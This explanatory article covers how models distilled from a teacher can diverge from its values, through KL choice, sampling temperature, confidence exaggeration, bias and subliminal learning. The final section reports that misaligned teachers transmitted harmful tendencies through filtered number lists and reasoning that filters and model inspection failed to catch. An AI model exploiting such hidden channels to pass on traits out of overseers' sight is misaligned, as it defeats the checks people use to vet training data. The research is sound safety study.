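# Why models trained to imitate another model can diverge from its values

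## What it means for a student to match its teacher's values

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to transfer much of a large model's skill to a smaller one that costs less to run, to merge several specialist models into one, or to make permanent a behaviour that a model otherwise shows only when prompted. A language model trained this way will also face questions on which its teacher had leanings, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, or whether to help with a request that might hurt somebody. The student's leanings can be weaker or stronger than the teacher's, or different on matters that nobody meant to change.

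A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. Preference tuning follows, using pairs of responses, or a reward learned from such pairs, to make the preferred kind more likely. The student in a distillation run may be a base model or an assistant whose habits post-training has already shaped, and what "moving towards the teacher" means depends on which it is.

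### What the teacher supplies

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) divides the field by whether the teacher gives the student an answer, a set of token probabilities or a judgment of something the student wrote.

The simplest training signal is sampled text. The teacher writes answers to ten thousand exercises, and SFT makes the student more likely to produce those answers. If the teacher would say yes to some question 70% of the time, one sampled answer is either a yes or a no and doesn't reveal the 70%.

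A teacher's token probabilities carry more information than its text output. After the words "Should the city ban cars? My answer is", the teacher might put 70% on "yes" and 30% on "no", and the student learns both numbers from one example. A developer who can see only the teacher's text cannot use these probabilities.

When training uses scores on the student's own text, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it, for example 8 out of 10. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version for teachers that return only text. The current student writes several complete responses (rollouts) to a prompt, these are judged against the teacher's own responses to that prompt, and the student is updated on the result. Preference tuning on a fixed set of teacher-written pairs differs because the current student may not have written any of the text in the pairs.

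In distillation, the choice of who writes the training text is separate from the choice of what the teacher provides for it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher provides token probabilities for it. If the student makes a wrong step in a proof, it gets guidance on how to continue from there, which a set of example proofs would not provide.

### The value distribution

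To ask whether a student has its teacher's values, one needs something to count. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, treat a model's values as hidden positions that become visible in the stances it takes on prompts that call for a judgment. For a topic T they define the model's value as

v(T) = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ], for s = support, neutral, oppose.

Here x is a prompt on the topic, y is the model's response to x, and p(s | x, y, T) is the probability that the response takes stance s. E is the average over prompts and the model's possible responses to each. The result is three numbers that add up to 1. A model with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on immigration has an average probability of 60% for support, 30% for neutrality and 10% for opposition. The stance is toward the topic, however the question is worded, so a model that says "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"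 opposes immigration.

To estimate these numbers, Bhatia and colleagues asked a model 50 questions on each of 11 topics and drew five responses to each question, giving 250 responses per topic. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then assigned a probability to each stance. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. The same idea extends to choices other than support and opposition, such as whether to comply or refuse, or whether to give cautious or bold advice. In this wider sense, a value distribution is how often a model takes each possible stance or choice over a set of value-laden prompts.

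A student can match its teacher's average over a set of questions and still answer individual questions differently. Suppose a teacher answers each of 100 questions with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, while a student always answers "yes" to 60 of the questions and "no" to the other 40. Both have the value distribution (0.6, 0, 0.4). But if someone asks each of them the same question ten times, the teacher will almost certainly give a mix of answers, and the student will give the same answer every time.

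A per-question measure detects this. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people by taking, for each scenario, the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model responses that favoured a given action. If the teacher takes the place of the people, the student in the example is off by 40 points on each of its 60 yes-questions and by 60 points on each of its 40 no-questions. The average gap is 48 points, even though the two models have identical means.

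Real models look more like that student than like the 60/40 teacher. Taubenfeld and colleagues told 25 models to commit to a single recommendation, then drew 20 responses from each model to each of 2,262 advice scenarios. Where human annotators split about evenly, a model's repeated responses still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. So two models can easily have the same average while giving consistent but different answers to individual questions. An average can also hide changes in individual results when only the measuring instrument changes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a benchmark in which one model judges the answers of others. Replacing the judge moved the overall score by 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, 19 percentage points more than repeat runs of the unchanged setup.

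### How far the student has moved

For a single trait, three measurements are enough to describe a distillation run: how often the student showed the trait before training on the teacher (its starting level), how often the teacher shows it, and how often the student shows it afterwards. The transfer ratio puts them together:

transfer ratio = (student after training − starting level) / (teacher − starting level).

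If a student initially recommends the risky option in 10% of scenarios and its teacher does so in 40%, the gap is 30 points. If the student ends at 25%, the ratio is 15/30, or 0.5. If it ends at 55%, the ratio is 45/30, or 1.5. If it drops to 5%, the ratio is −5/30, or about −0.17, because the student has moved away from the teacher. A ratio of 1 means that the student matches the teacher, a lower ratio is an undershoot, and a higher one is an overshoot. The formula also works when the teacher shows less of the trait than the student did at the start. In that case, an overshoot means that the student ends with even less of it than the teacher.

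A ratio of the same shape already has a following. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on the labels of weak ones and reported the "performance gap recovered", which is

(strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. The anchors differ, and it is easy to trip over this. The teacher sits at 0 on their scale, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly scores nothing. On the transfer ratio the teacher sits at 1.

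Results reported with the older ratio still show what can go wrong. Values above 1 occur in ordinary use. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports 119.51% for a student with 21.2% accuracy, where the weak model had 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%. Those two anchors are only 8.2 points apart, so each point of accuracy adds about 12 points to the ratio. When the anchors are closer still, the ratio becomes meaningless. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) gives no ratio for one pair of models on a commonsense test because the weak model scored 0.894, above the supposed ceiling of 0.891. A student that scored 0.900, better than both, would have received a ratio of −2.

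The transfer ratio has the same weakness. With a starting level of 10% and a teacher at 12%, a student at 11% gets 0.5 and a student at 13% gets 1.5. If each rate comes from 550 independent answers, the standard error on a 10% rate is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance could produce either ratio. The highest possible ratio also depends on the teacher's rate. From a start of 10%, it is 3 for a student of the 40% teacher but only about 1.06 for a student of a teacher at 95%. Any ranking of overshoots from different experiments should therefore include the raw percentages.

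All three measurements also have to come from the same test. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models 138 questions about the ordinary meaning of words, with nine wordings of each question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of question and model, the model gave one judgment for some wordings and the opposite judgment for others. If the starting level came from one wording and the final level from another, the wording alone could account for the apparent shift. Using the same test is difficult even in careful studies when the student starts as a pretrained model. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, add the word "Response:" to the prompts of base models to get them to answer at all.

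An off-target shift is a change in a trait that the training was not meant to change. For example, when a developer distils a teacher's skill at multiple-choice exams, the student's views on abortion might also change. The shift may be towards the teacher, in which case the transfer ratio still describes it, or in a direction the teacher never leaned.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

When the teacher supplies token probabilities, the training procedure needs a number for how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes one of two values depending on which model comes first. At a given point in a text, with u running over all possible next tokens,

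forward KL = Σ teacher(u) × log[ teacher(u) / student(u) ],

reverse KL = Σ student(u) × log[ student(u) / teacher(u) ].

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to something the teacher often says. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of text sampled from the teacher, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out, which connects it to SFT on sampled answers. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so it penalises the student for saying what the teacher would not say, but only lightly for omitting one of the teacher's alternatives. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) notes in its derivation that reverse KL is infinite if the student gives any probability to a token to which the teacher gives none.

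Both divergences are zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and positive otherwise. Perfect training would therefore reach the same minimum with either divergence if the student can match the teacher exactly, but the choice between them matters if it cannot.

Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose distribution has two separate humps of equal size and a student that can form only one. Forward KL produces a wide hump across both, with much of its mass in the valley between them. Reverse KL produces a hump close to one of the two, and either one fits equally well. If the horizontal axis represents a scale from opposition to support, the student trained with forward KL is mostly neutral, which the teacher hardly ever is, while the one trained with reverse KL favors one side.

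Forward and reverse KL can also lead to different average answers. Suppose a teacher answers yes to one question 90% of the time and to another 50% of the time, and the student can't tell the two questions apart, so it has to give both the same probability of yes. Forward KL is lowest at the plain mean, 70%. Reverse KL is lowest at the geometric mean, rescaled so that yes and no add up to 1. That gives √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67 for yes and √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22 for no, which rescales to 75% yes. A student that started at 50% and reached 75% would have a transfer ratio of 1.25 without any fault in its training. If the teacher's probabilities were 99% and 50%, the difference would be much larger, with 74.5% under forward KL and about 91% under reverse KL, because reverse KL heavily penalizes answering no to a question where the teacher almost never does.

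Large language models can tell most questions apart, but a student can still fail to match its teacher even when it has the capacity to do so. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* that trained students depart from their teacher's probabilities even when both have the same architecture and an exact copy is possible.

### Why a low training loss leaves values open

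Suppose a student trained on 10,000 arithmetic exercises reproduces the teacher's probabilities perfectly on all of them. Its loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) is then as low as it can be. A second student with the same behaviour on those exercises but the opposite views on immigration would have the same loss, because the loss is an average over the training prompts and none of them concerns immigration. The student's answers to value-laden prompts are therefore underdetermined, meaning that any answer is consistent with the training signal. The answer it gives depends on its weights before training, the changes the optimiser made to fit the arithmetic, and how closely the network connects arithmetic to politics.

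The same gap can appear within a single conversation. A student that trains on the teacher's text only practises continuing what the teacher wrote. Once it begins an answer in a way the teacher never would, it has to continue from text that its training didn't cover. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning that a small error rate at each step, measured along the expert's own path, can in the worst case lead to a total loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. Errors therefore have much more room to compound in a 400-word piece of advice than in a one-word answer to an opinion question.

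Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a student can stay close to its teacher in task accuracy or perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text) and still differ in truthfulness and ethical judgment, partly because the training text contains few examples of either. Their experiment gives this some support. They used pairs of good and bad responses to adjust the weights of small students distilled from a GPT-2 teacher. The students' scores on an ethics measure improved by 5.3% to 8.6%, while perplexity on the distillation task worsened by 1.56% at most. Two students can therefore perform almost equally on the distilled task and still differ on an ethics measure, although the differences here are modest and the models tiny by current standards. Teachers can differ far more. *Imprinting* (2026) reports two teachers, built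 from the same model, that scored 74.0% and 74.5% on a knowledge test but 24.9% and 56.3% on harm avoidance.

A student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when no training prompt mentions it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers post-trained teachers on opinion data, then had them answer ordinary task questions that didn't ask for opinions. They trained three student models on those answers. On average, students of a teacher tuned towards one group's views sided with that group more than students of its counterpart did. The training loss underdetermines a student's values, so it can't be used to predict whether a given student will adopt its teacher's.

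### Text that misrepresents its teacher

Even with the right prompts, the training text may not be a fair sample of the teacher's output. The most common reason is temperature, a setting developers use when they generate text. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, which raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The probabilities stay the same when t is 1, while lower values make likely tokens even more likely.

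Suppose a teacher answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and a developer samples its answers at a temperature of 0.5. Sampling at that temperature squares each probability, giving 0.49 and 0.09, and then rescales them to add up to 1, so about 84% of the answers in the training data are "yes". A student that imitates those data perfectly also says yes about 84% of the time, and if it began at 50%, its transfer ratio is about 1.7. As the temperature approaches zero, the target narrows to the teacher's top choice alone, a limit that *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes for training on token probabilities. At that limit the student always says yes, and the ratio is 2.5.

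The student can correctly be described either as overshooting its teacher or as faithfully copying the teacher as the developer ran it. Which description the results support depends on the temperatures used in testing. With both models at temperature 1, the teacher scores 70% and the student 84%. With both at 0.5, the teacher scores 84% and the student 97%. With the teacher at 0.5 and the student at 1, both score 84%, so the test shows no overshoot. Bhatia and colleagues sample at 0.7, where this teacher would score 77%. This is fine as long as they use the same temperature for every model in the comparison.

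The arithmetic assumes that one token determines the stance. In free text, a lower temperature favours the most likely wording, which may not express the most likely stance. Suppose that the teacher's 70% support is spread over seven different opening words at 10% each, while its 30% opposition always begins with "No". Squaring these probabilities gives support a total weight of 0.07 and opposition a weight of 0.09. Support falls to 44%, so a student that imitates the data perfectly opposes more often than it supports, unlike its teacher. Song and Zheng note more generally that sharpening the distribution for each token differs from sharpening the distribution over whole responses.

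Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, show the concentrating effect in trained models. They generated ten million sequences from a 360-million-parameter model at each of four temperatures from 0.8 to 1.0, and trained a 135-million-parameter student on each set. They then measured the average log-probability that a larger reference model assigned to each student's text (precision) and that each student assigned to the reference's text (recall), where less negative is better. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 raised precision from −4.52 to −0.79 and lowered recall from −4.05 to −4.35. The student produced more typical text and covered less of the rest. Cha and Cho tested only pretraining and did not measure opinions, so extending the result to stances is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

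If the student imitates perfectly and the answer is a single token, the distortion is reversible, since sampling the 84/16 student at a temperature of 2 restores the 70/30 split, but actual students imitate imperfectly. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) finds that the output of OLMo, an openly documented language model, is less diverse than the text it learned from. Closing the gap on the paper's diversity measure required a temperature of about 1.9, and at that setting the output still did not follow the distribution of the training data.

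## Classifiers that exaggerate their teacher's confidence

For each input, a classifier gives a probability to every class in a fixed set. Researchers who distil one classifier into another can therefore compare the two on every input, which is much harder with free text. Nagarajan and colleagues made this comparison with students that departed from their teachers even when an exact copy was possible. When the teacher gave its top class a low probability, the student usually gave that class an even lower one. In some settings, the student also gave that class a higher probability than the teacher did when the teacher's was already high. Low-temperature sampling can't explain this, because these students trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

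### Plotting the student against the teacher

The experiments cover 18 image settings and 12 text settings, each with one teacher and one student. The image models labelled photographs from four datasets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, and the much larger ImageNet. The text models were versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language encoder, and learned tasks such as identifying the topic of a news story.

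For every input, Nagarajan and colleagues took the class that the teacher ranked first and compared the probability p that the teacher and the student each gave it. They converted p to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], which is 0 at 50% and spreads out the values near 0% and 100%. They then plotted each input as a point, with the teacher's log-odds on the horizontal axis and the student's on the vertical one. If the student copied the teacher perfectly, every point would lie on the diagonal. If the teacher gives its top class 60% and the student gives it 45%, the point (0.41, −0.20) lies below the diagonal. If the teacher gives 90% and the student 94%, the point (2.20, 2.75) lies above it. Together, points like these rise more steeply than the diagonal, which shows that the student exaggerates the teacher's confidence.

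The same student can therefore be less confident than its teacher on one input and more confident on another. An untrained model with 100 classes assigns about 1% to each, so the transfer ratio, measured from that baseline, is 44/59, or 0.75, on the first input and 93/89, or 1.04, on the second.

When the teacher's confidence was low, students tended to be even less confident on test images in all 18 settings, though the effect was faint in some. On training images, this happened in 13 settings. When the teacher's confidence was high, students tended to be even more confident in only a few image settings. In text classification, students were often much more or much less confident than the teacher when its confidence was low. When its confidence was high, they differed from it less and were mostly more confident. This pattern was clear in four text settings, weaker in four, and missing in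 the other four, all of which paired models of different sizes.

To quantify what the plots show, Nagarajan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the least confident quarter of the points for images and the most confident quarter for text. A slope above 1 indicates exaggeration. On test images, every slope was above 1, ranging from 1.03 to 1.60. On test text, seven of the 12 slopes were above 1, and the values ranged from 0.38 to 21.53, so the slope is not a reliable measure for text.

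The slopes on test images were still between 1.13 and 1.37 in self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same architecture, so a student's smaller size can't be the whole cause. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained for about twice as long on two image datasets, the effect remained, although they leave open whether training ten times as long would remove it.

Part of the pattern on test data could be a selection effect. The class that a teacher ranks first tends to be one whose probability it has overestimated, so a second model of equal quality would on average assign that class a lower probability. The difference should be largest when several classes are plausible, which is also when the teacher's confidence is low. When Nagarajan and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct class instead of the teacher's first choice, most of the shortfall on test images disappeared.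 The training images are better evidence because the teacher's first choice on them is usually the correct label, so selection has less effect.

### Strong patterns first

The second result in the paper concerns gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks by adjusting their weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Inputs vary a great deal along some combinations of features and only slightly along others. Gradient descent fits the patterns along the strong directions first. In linear regression from zero weights, after training time t, the fraction of a pattern that the model has fitted is

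1 − e^(−λt),

where λ measures the strength of the direction. With unlimited time every pattern reaches 1. If training stops earlier, the weak ones lag behind. A student that trains for time s on the outputs of a teacher that trained for time T fits the fraction

(1 − e^(−λs)) × (1 − e^(−λT)).

The teacher captures only part of each weak pattern, and the student captures only part of that. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that when the student and a model trained on the original labels have fitted a strong direction equally well, the student has always fitted a weaker direction less well.

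An invented example shows the size of this effect. Suppose λ is 3.00 for a strong pattern and 0.69 for a weak one, and the teacher trains for one unit of time. The teacher fits the strong pattern to 0.95 and the weak one to 0.50. A student trained for the same time on the teacher's outputs reaches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, on the strong pattern and 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25, on the weak one. Both patterns have shrunk, but the ratio between them has grown from 1.9 to 3.6. This agrees with the theorem. When the teacher was at 0.90 on the strong pattern, a little earlier in training, it had already fitted 0.42 of the weak one, compared with the student's 0.25.

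A student can become more confident than its teacher when patterns disagree, even though each pattern only shrinks. Suppose that on some input the strong pattern pushes towards "yes" with a force of 1 and the weak one towards "no" with the same force. The teacher's net push towards "yes" is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, while the student's is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The transfer ratio for the net push is about 1.45, although the ratios for the two patterns are 0.95 and 0.50. The student overshoots because it loses more of the weak pattern than of the strong one.

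Real networks are nonlinear, so Nagarajan and colleagues also tracked the weights of small networks during training, projecting them onto randomly chosen pairs of directions in the data. In nearly all pairs, the student's first layer favoured the stronger direction more than the teacher's did. Results for a deeper layer of an image network were mixed, and in a few pairs the student favoured the stronger direction less.

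Nagarajan and colleagues randomly mislabeled 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images. No broad pattern explains these errors, so a network can fit them only through weak directions. The teacher gave the wrong labels low probability, and a student with the same architecture exaggerated this by giving them even less. Such exaggeration helps when the weak patterns are mostly noise, and here the student reached 72.7% test accuracy, against 69.8% for the teacher. On ImageNet, where the teacher had fitted only 78% of its training labels, self-distillation did not improve accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that the student lost weak patterns that it needed.

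### Repeated rounds

In the toy case, each student can become the teacher of the next. Every round multiplies the strong pattern by 0.95 and the weak one by 0.50.

| Model | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Strong ÷ weak | Strong − weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| First student | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| Second student | 0.86 | 0.13 | 6.9 | 0.73 |
| Third student | 0.81 | 0.06 | 13.0 | 0.75 |
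| Fourth student | 0.77 | 0.03 | 24.8 | 0.74 |

The ratio grows without limit, but the net push peaks at the third student. After that, the weak pattern is almost gone, so the net push shrinks as the strong pattern slowly decays.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, had already published a theory of such chains. They model training as choosing the simplest function, by some measure such as smoothness, whose average squared error on the training labels stays within a fixed tolerance, rather than as gradient descent on a network. The function's predictions become the labels for the next round. Each round multiplies every component of the labels by d / (d + c), where d is the component's strength and c is a positive number that depends on the tolerance, so components with smaller d shrink more. Mobahi and colleagues prove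 that after t rounds the ratio of a stronger component to a weaker one is at least bᵗ, for some number b greater than 1. This ratio corresponds to the sequence 1.9, 3.6, 6.9 in the table.

The labels shrink with each round while the error tolerance stays the same, so eventually a function that is zero everywhere is accurate enough, and every later round returns zero. In an example with eleven noisy points from a sine curve, the fit first improved, then became too smooth, and collapsed to zero after four rounds.

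Mobahi and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used chains of more than ten rounds and ran each chain ten times. Accuracy on the original training labels dropped from round to round, while accuracy on test images rose and then declined.

The two theories disagree about early stopping. According to Mobahi and colleagues, stopping early (which for them means accepting a larger error) does not concentrate the model on its strong components and can even do the reverse. Nagarajan and colleagues reply that this holds only without gradient descent. In their setting, stopping early keeps the model from fully learning weak patterns, and distillation adds to this effect. A linear student that trained forever would copy its teacher exactly, so how far a student diverges from its teacher depends on its training time as well as its training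 signal.

### Spurious cues and stereotypes

A preference for strong patterns does harm when those patterns are misleading. In one standard test, a model must tell land birds from water birds in pictures where the background, land or water, is an unreliable clue. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, examined whether distillation passes on a teacher's resistance to such clues. They trained teachers in the standard way and with eight debiasing methods, using four model families in five sizes on two text and two image datasets, and ran each experiment three times. Their main measure, the spurious gap, is a model's score on ordinary test inputs minus its score on inputs where the misleading clue doesn't help.

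They conclude that students become more biased than their teachers. On average, the students scored 5.1 points lower than the teachers on ordinary inputs and 7.3 points lower on hard ones. By these figures the spurious gap widened by 2.2 points, but the same table gives the difference in the gap as 12.7 points. The averages can't all come from one simple subtraction, so the direction of the result is easier to trust than its size. The pattern also has exceptions. Students of the largest teachers mostly lost more points on ordinary inputs than on hard ones, which narrowed their gap, and some students correctly answered hard inputs that their teachers got wrong.

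Most of these students were smaller than their teachers, and small models may rely on shortcuts however they are trained. Cheng and colleagues therefore also trained models of the students' sizes without a teacher. These did slightly worse than the distilled students on ordinary inputs and about equally well on hard ones, which suggests that much of the difference between teacher and student comes from size. Comparing a teacher with a student of the same size rules out size as the cause. On the image datasets, the student's spurious gap was 1.6 to 2.5 points wider than the teacher's at four of the five sizes and 0.1 points narrower at the largest. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' account, but the effect is small and each setting was run only three times.

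A stronger teacher did not solve the problem. With the smallest student, replacing a medium teacher with a larger one widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points under standard training. Training on data in which the clue was less useful helped most, cutting the 12.7-point figure to 8.2. Distilling in steps through intermediate sizes cut it to 9.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights cut it only to 11.5.

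Results for social stereotypes are less consistent. Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, distilled BERT, a pretrained text encoder with 12 layers, into students with one to 12 layers. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained three teachers from different random starts and measured bias in several ways. One test uses nearly two million sentence pairs such as "physician bought a car" and "woman bought a car", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, and counts how often the model classifies them correctly. Other tests examine the model's internal representations, for example by checking whether words for women lie closer to words for art than to words for science.

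Students with six to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. Bias peaked at four layers on most tests, and students with fewer layers were mostly less biased. Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest that models of limited capacity rely more on biases in the data. The smallest students fit that explanation only if they were too weak to learn even the biases. This is plausible, since their accuracy on the task also fell more sharply. Although the 12-layer students resemble self-distillation, in the main experiment they started from random weights while the teachers started from pretrained BERT, so the two differed in more than the training signal. The bias scores also varied widely, especially among the three teachers, so it is hard to say how much more biased any student was than the teachers.

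### From classifiers to the values of language models

The argument applies only partly to distilled language models. A language model that picks its next token is also a classifier, with the vocabulary as its classes, and its training also stops after a finite time, so a distilled model might exaggerate its teacher's leanings.

The theorem assumes a student that starts from zero, but a language-model student usually starts from pretrained weights. Under the same linear mathematics, each pattern then moves a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the way from the student's starting value to the teacher's. This fraction, the pattern's transfer ratio, is always between 0 and 1. If the student in the toy case starts with 0.80 of the weak pattern and its teacher has 0.50, the student ends at 0.65. Its weak patterns don't fade, because it keeps part of what it started with. It can still overshoot where strong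 and weak patterns disagree, but the direction of the overshoot now also depends on the student's starting point.

Model size is another difference. Developers mostly distil large language models into smaller ones. Nagarajan and colleagues paired models of different sizes in six text settings, and four of these showed no clear exaggeration.

Exaggerated confidence can also leave a student's average stance unchanged. Suppose distillation multiplies a model's log-odds by 1.2. If the teacher says "yes" to every question 70% of the time, the student says it 73% of the time. If the teacher instead says "yes" 70% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the rest, the student's rates become 73% and 27%. The teacher and student both average 50%, so only a per-question measure would show the change.

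Direct measurements of confidence in language models disagree. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which comes closest to the original plots, compares the next-token confidence of student models with that of teachers of several sizes. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities had the most trouble matching its confidence where it was highest, and they understated it there. Where the students were unsure, they were less confident than the larger teachers, although grouping tokens by the student's own confidence automatically produces some of that difference. Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were overconfident at nearly every level, as expected when the training target puts all the probability on one token.

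A teacher's overconfidence can also pass to a student without growing. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a language-model teacher averaged 74.5% confidence in its chosen answers but only 44.7% accuracy. Its student averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 30 points to 21, though the ratio of confidence to accuracy rose slightly, from 1.67 to 1.80. A second student, which learned from a probe (a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activations), was much better calibrated, with 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy.

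Exaggeration did appear in a test of confidence that models state in words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses self-distillation on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On the tenth of questions where overconfidence was worst, the original model stated an average confidence of 67.5% and was right 14.1% of the time. A student trained on those stated scores reported 75.6%. A second student started from the same base model but was trained on a probe's estimates. The probe's average was 19.1%, and the student reported 29.5%. A general tendency to exaggerate would have pushed the second student below 19.1%, so these figures look more like a shared tendency to state high confidence.

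These tests measure how sure a model is of a token or an answer, so applying the result to political or moral stances is still an argument by analogy. There is less evidence for agents, which are models that act over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents is largely untested. It lists compounding imitation errors as one reason calibration might not transfer.

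## Number lists that carry a teacher's preferences

A student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from lists of numbers the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. They call it subliminal learning when a model picks up a trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait.

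To create a teacher that loves owls, the researchers either fine-tune a model to have that trait or tell it that it loves owls in a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. The teacher then continues number sequences, producing output such as "285, 574, 384", and a filter discards anything that departs from a strict format. The researchers use SFT to train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and then ask this student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" A control student gets the same training on numbers from the original model, which lacks the trait.

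When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the version of the paper in *Nature*. The release gives no rate for the teacher, so these figures only set a lower bound on the transfer ratio. If the starting level is the control's 12%, the ratio is at least 48/88, or 0.55, when the teacher always names its favourite, and higher when it does so less often. A teacher explicitly told to love owls probably names them nearly always, in which case the student's preference would be weaker than the teacher's.

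Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number lists, and the student still became misaligned. This also happened when a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems and a filter kept only correct, harmless-looking answers. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

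The evidence suggests that the students weren't responding to a hint the filters had missed. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the traits in the data and read many examples themselves, but neither approach worked reliably. Stronger evidence came from changing the student. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model, but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A hint with a general meaning should have affected both.

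Some of the signal may lie in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that matched the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers, which destroyed any pattern of order or context. Students trained on these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M, a small open base model, and two of its variants, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models with a billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the importance of number frequencies seems to depend on the model.

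### The theorem for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

A simplified case shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared initial weights by a small change a. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about Ja, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs, a step of size η changes its weights by

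b = η JᵀJa, so a · b = η |Ja|² ≥ 0.

The student's change b points partly along the teacher's change a whenever a affects the outputs used for training, that is, whenever Ja is not zero. If Ja is zero, b still does not point away from a.

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. Their sum determines which numbers it writes, and the second weight alone determines how much it likes owls. The teacher's first weight is still 0 but its second is 1, so its sum is 1. The student trains only on the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the sum equally, so gradient descent raises them equally, and the student reaches a sum of 1 with both at 0.5. It writes exactly the same numbers as the teacher but likes owls half as much, a transfer ratio of 0.5. If the first weight controls a liking for oaks, the student has also come to like oaks more, which is an off-target shift. In a model with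 different initial weights, learning the same numbers might not change its liking for owls, or might reduce it.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size, and it applies only to a small step, while real students take hundreds or thousands of steps. It doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because such a teacher has the same weights as the student. It also shows that a shared starting point is sufficient for the result, but doesn't rule out transfer without one.

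Cloud and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, and never trained on digit images or on the ten outputs that stand for digits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student still classified over 50% of test digits correctly, where chance would give about 10%.

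### A direction added to the activations

When a teacher gets its preference from a prompt, the prompt changes the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it reads a text, but not its weights. Researchers can also push a model towards some behaviour by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. Blank and colleagues propose that the prompt "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's number lists.

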